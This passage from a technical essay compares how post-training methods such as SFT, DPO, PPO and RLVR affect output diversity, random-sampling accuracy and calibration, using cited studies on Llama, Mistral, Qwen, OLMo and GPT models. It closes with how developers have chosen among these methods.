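A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003, which was trained with PPO. Its answers did not concentrate on 97, and across several prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The post takes this as evidence that text-davinci-002's narrow outputs didn't come from training on RLHF samples. That inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came later and can't have generated those samples.

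One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were much more alike than text-davinci-002's, and that next-token entropy wouldn't reveal this. OpenAI once overoptimized a model for positive sentiment until its stories kept ending in wedding parties. A model like that might have many choices for each word and still reach the same ending. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Whether a model looks collapsed can therefore depend on which kind of variety is measured.

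### Random choices in newer models

Open models allow a better version of the random-number test, because researchers can compare a tuned model with the base model it came from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose at random according to five stated distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split. They made 200 calls for each and measured the error by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. The table shows the average error:

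| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Mistral's public description of its model mentions supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but not RLHF, yet the model's error rose more than that of Llama, which had been through preference tuning. SFT alone can evidently cause much of this increase in error. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on the two hardest distributions.

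Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo 2, a fully open model, through its training. The error was 0.236 in the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. SFT and DPO each added about 0.09. Since DPO came second and used different data, these similar increases don't show that the two methods are equally harmful.

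Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen 2.5 Coder had trillions more tokens of ordinary training than the Qwen base model, and its error was slightly lower, at 0.168.

Jang and colleagues also tested the effect of scaling the change that SFT made to OLMo 2's weights. The error was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125%. The method and data stayed the same, so this is fairly direct evidence that the size of the update matters. However, distance in weights is not the same as KL divergence, and pushing a network past the point where training stopped may also damage it in other ways.

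The tuned models hadn't lost the underlying knowledge. GPT-4o's average error was 0.52 when Jang and colleagues asked it for one random choice at a time, but 0.03 when they asked it to write down the probabilities. This agrees with the experiments on verbalized sampling, in which asking for several answers at once recovered much of the missing variety.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) published the most detailed study of diversity in a released model family, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, code, mathematics, creative writing and contested questions of value. Each checkpoint generated 16 responses to every prompt.

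The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model:

- *Think* writes out its reasoning before it answers. SFT used about 2.3 million examples from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- *Instruct* answers directly. It went through the same sequence of methods, but its 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, and its DPO data also differed.
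- *RL-Zero* skipped SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring anything, so the scores describe only the final answers. Their main measure was much like Kirk and colleagues' measure of variety in meaning among responses to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

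| | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed 4 points of diversity from the Think line and 23 from the Instruct line. Think had less diversity left before DPO, but that explains only part of the gap, because DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think and more than a third of what remained in Instruct. Knowing that a developer used DPO is therefore not enough to predict how much diversity the model lost at that stage.

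Karouzos and colleagues attribute the different patterns to data. Two similar teachers give a narrow set of examples, so imitating them removes most of the variety at once. They suggest DPO then had little effect on Think because both responses in a pair were already close to what the model would write, so the gradients were small. This is doubtful for Olmo 3, because its preference pairs came from two Qwen models, not from Olmo.

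#### Two lines that aren't independent

The Instruct line started SFT from the Think SFT model, which retained only 38% of the base model's diversity, rather than from the base model itself. Instruct's SFT raised that to 62%, so the 38-point loss in the table is a 62-point loss followed by a 24-point recovery. The recovery is encouraging for anyone hoping to repair a narrow model with broader data, but the table doesn't compare the two kinds of SFT data from the same starting point.

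Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not where it ends up, and that raising the final level probably requires a different algorithm. The similar final scores of 38% and 34% would support this if the two models had been trained separately. But Instruct started from Think's weights, so part of the similarity may come from their shared training.

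The study is also observational in that nobody retrained Think on Instruct's data or vice versa. The two lines differ in their preference pairs as well as their SFT examples. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, describes adding multi-turn conversations to Instruct's preference data and adjusting response lengths to encourage concise answers. Either change could have affected how much diversity DPO removed.

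#### Why RL-Zero kept so much variety

The 93% figure may reflect how little the RL-Zero models had changed, since a model that still behaves much like its base model will keep most of its variety. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred those of Think and Instruct more than 97% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless and that SFT and DPO cause the loss of variety.

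Karouzos and colleagues compared finished checkpoints rather than checkpoints at equal KL divergence, but one of their comparisons is at equal accuracy. When they stopped Think from writing out its reasoning, it solved about 49% of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. This makes KL divergence a less complete explanation, although a reasoning model prevented from writing out its reasoning is an unusual comparison.

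The reinforcement learning also differed from the kind used on human preferences in that its rewards came from automatic checks and it had no KL penalty. By contrast, PPO against a learned reward model left almost no variety among responses to the same prompt in Kirk and colleagues' summarization experiments. Even within RL-Zero, diversity varied with the reward. Models rewarded for following explicit instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity, while those rewarded for working code retained 88%.

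#### How much of the loss was useful?

Some of the variety in a base model's answers consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and about 83% on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Removing mistakes therefore accounts for most of the narrowing on HumanEval but little of it on IFEval.

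The loss of diversity was also easy to miss in creative writing, because Think's stories varied far more in wording than the base model's even though they were much more alike in meaning. Turning off the reasoning didn't restore diversity on most tasks, so the format of Think's responses can't be the main cause.

### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of calibration in a released model. On a subset of MMLU, the expected calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training with PPO. The two models differ by everything OpenAI did between pretraining and release, so the result doesn't show how much PPO contributed or whether DPO would have done better.

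A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) had reported a similar calibration problem in Anthropic's RLHF models. Raising the sampling temperature to 2.5 largely fixed it on several different tests. This temperature divides the log-odds between any two answers by 2.5, so with two options, a confidence of 99% becomes 86%.

As with Slocum and colleagues' DPO model, the success of such a simple repair suggests that tuning mostly exaggerated confidence the model already had.

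Raising the temperature works much less well when a model is supposed to choose at random. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's two most likely answers were more than 14 nats apart. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 reduced the distance between the model's outputs and the requested distributions from 0.32 to 0.25, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.14 or less.

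#### Measurements on open models

Open models let researchers compare stages of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared a Mistral base model with two Zephyr models trained from it, one with SFT alone and the other with SFT and then DPO. Only the DPO model was badly calibrated. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and SFT use a proper loss, which a model minimizes by giving each answer its true probability, and DPO doesn't. This is plausible, but the DPO stage also introduced new data.

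*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on identical data with SFT, GRPO and DPO. The SFT model was the best calibrated, and the GRPO and DPO models showed patterns similar to each other. If that holds more widely, the choice between imitating answers and optimizing a preference or reward matters more for calibration than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning.

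*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3 from its Llama base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The model's probabilities became more concentrated at each stage, and across the Llama and Mistral models tested, one count of confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7. The paper attributes this to "unconstrained reward optimization", but DPO's objective contains a constraint, even if it is weak in practice. The stages also ran in a fixed order and used different data, as in OLMo 2.

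Other recent results show how overconfident released models can be but don't identify the cause. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model had an average confidence of 83% on science questions, 49 points above its accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a DPO version of OLMo 2 was overconfident until the researchers adjusted its temperature.

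#### The prompt may be part of the cause

A before-and-after comparison can change the prompt as well as the model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in a chat format, so nobody knew how much of the miscalibration came from the format. The format may explain some of it. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, even though the weights are the same.

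Measured calibration also depends on how researchers obtain a model's confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to its answers, even after a temperature adjustment. But Leng and colleagues found that preference tuning inflated the stated confidence of two smaller open models, so neither measure is reliably better.

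### What developers chose

Developers' choices might seem to reveal which optimizer works best, since they can run private comparisons at a scale that academics can't afford. The published recipes have changed considerably:

| Model | Year | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | SFT, then PPO |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2023 | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling, with PPO added at the end |
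| Llama 3 Instruct | 2024 | Rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO, then RLVR |

Training for Qwen3, another widely used open model family, also ends with GRPO. These newer recipes use DPO for much of the preference training and reinforcement learning more for tasks where a program can check the answer, so labels such as "a DPO model" or "an RL model" no longer describe most of these models.

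One obvious reason for the change is that DPO takes less memory and computation than PPO. PPO needs up to four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the first two. If each network has 70 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the weights take up 560 gigabytes for PPO and 280 for DPO, not counting the other memory that training requires. *Large Language Models* (2026) notes that generating fresh answers adds to PPO's computation.

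Ease of use also affects which optimizer a team chooses. Xu and colleagues' PPO runs halved a model's score on introductory programming problems until they changed the settings. A team without time to find good settings could sensibly choose DPO even if well-tuned PPO would produce a better model. A company that already has a working PPO system has an incentive to keep using it.

Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 and reported that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. This result is evidence about Meta's data and its version of PPO, but not about reward hacking, calibration or diversity. A developer can easily overlook those when choosing a method by its benchmark scores and computing requirements.

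Developers also correct the faults they notice, which hides what the method would have done alone. OpenAI found that PPO made its models worse at some standard language tasks. To limit the damage, it mixed pretraining data into the PPO run, which it reports worked better than raising the KL penalty. Olmo 3's developers changed their preference data to make Instruct's answers shorter, so if Instruct is concise, that is little evidence about whether DPO lengthens responses.
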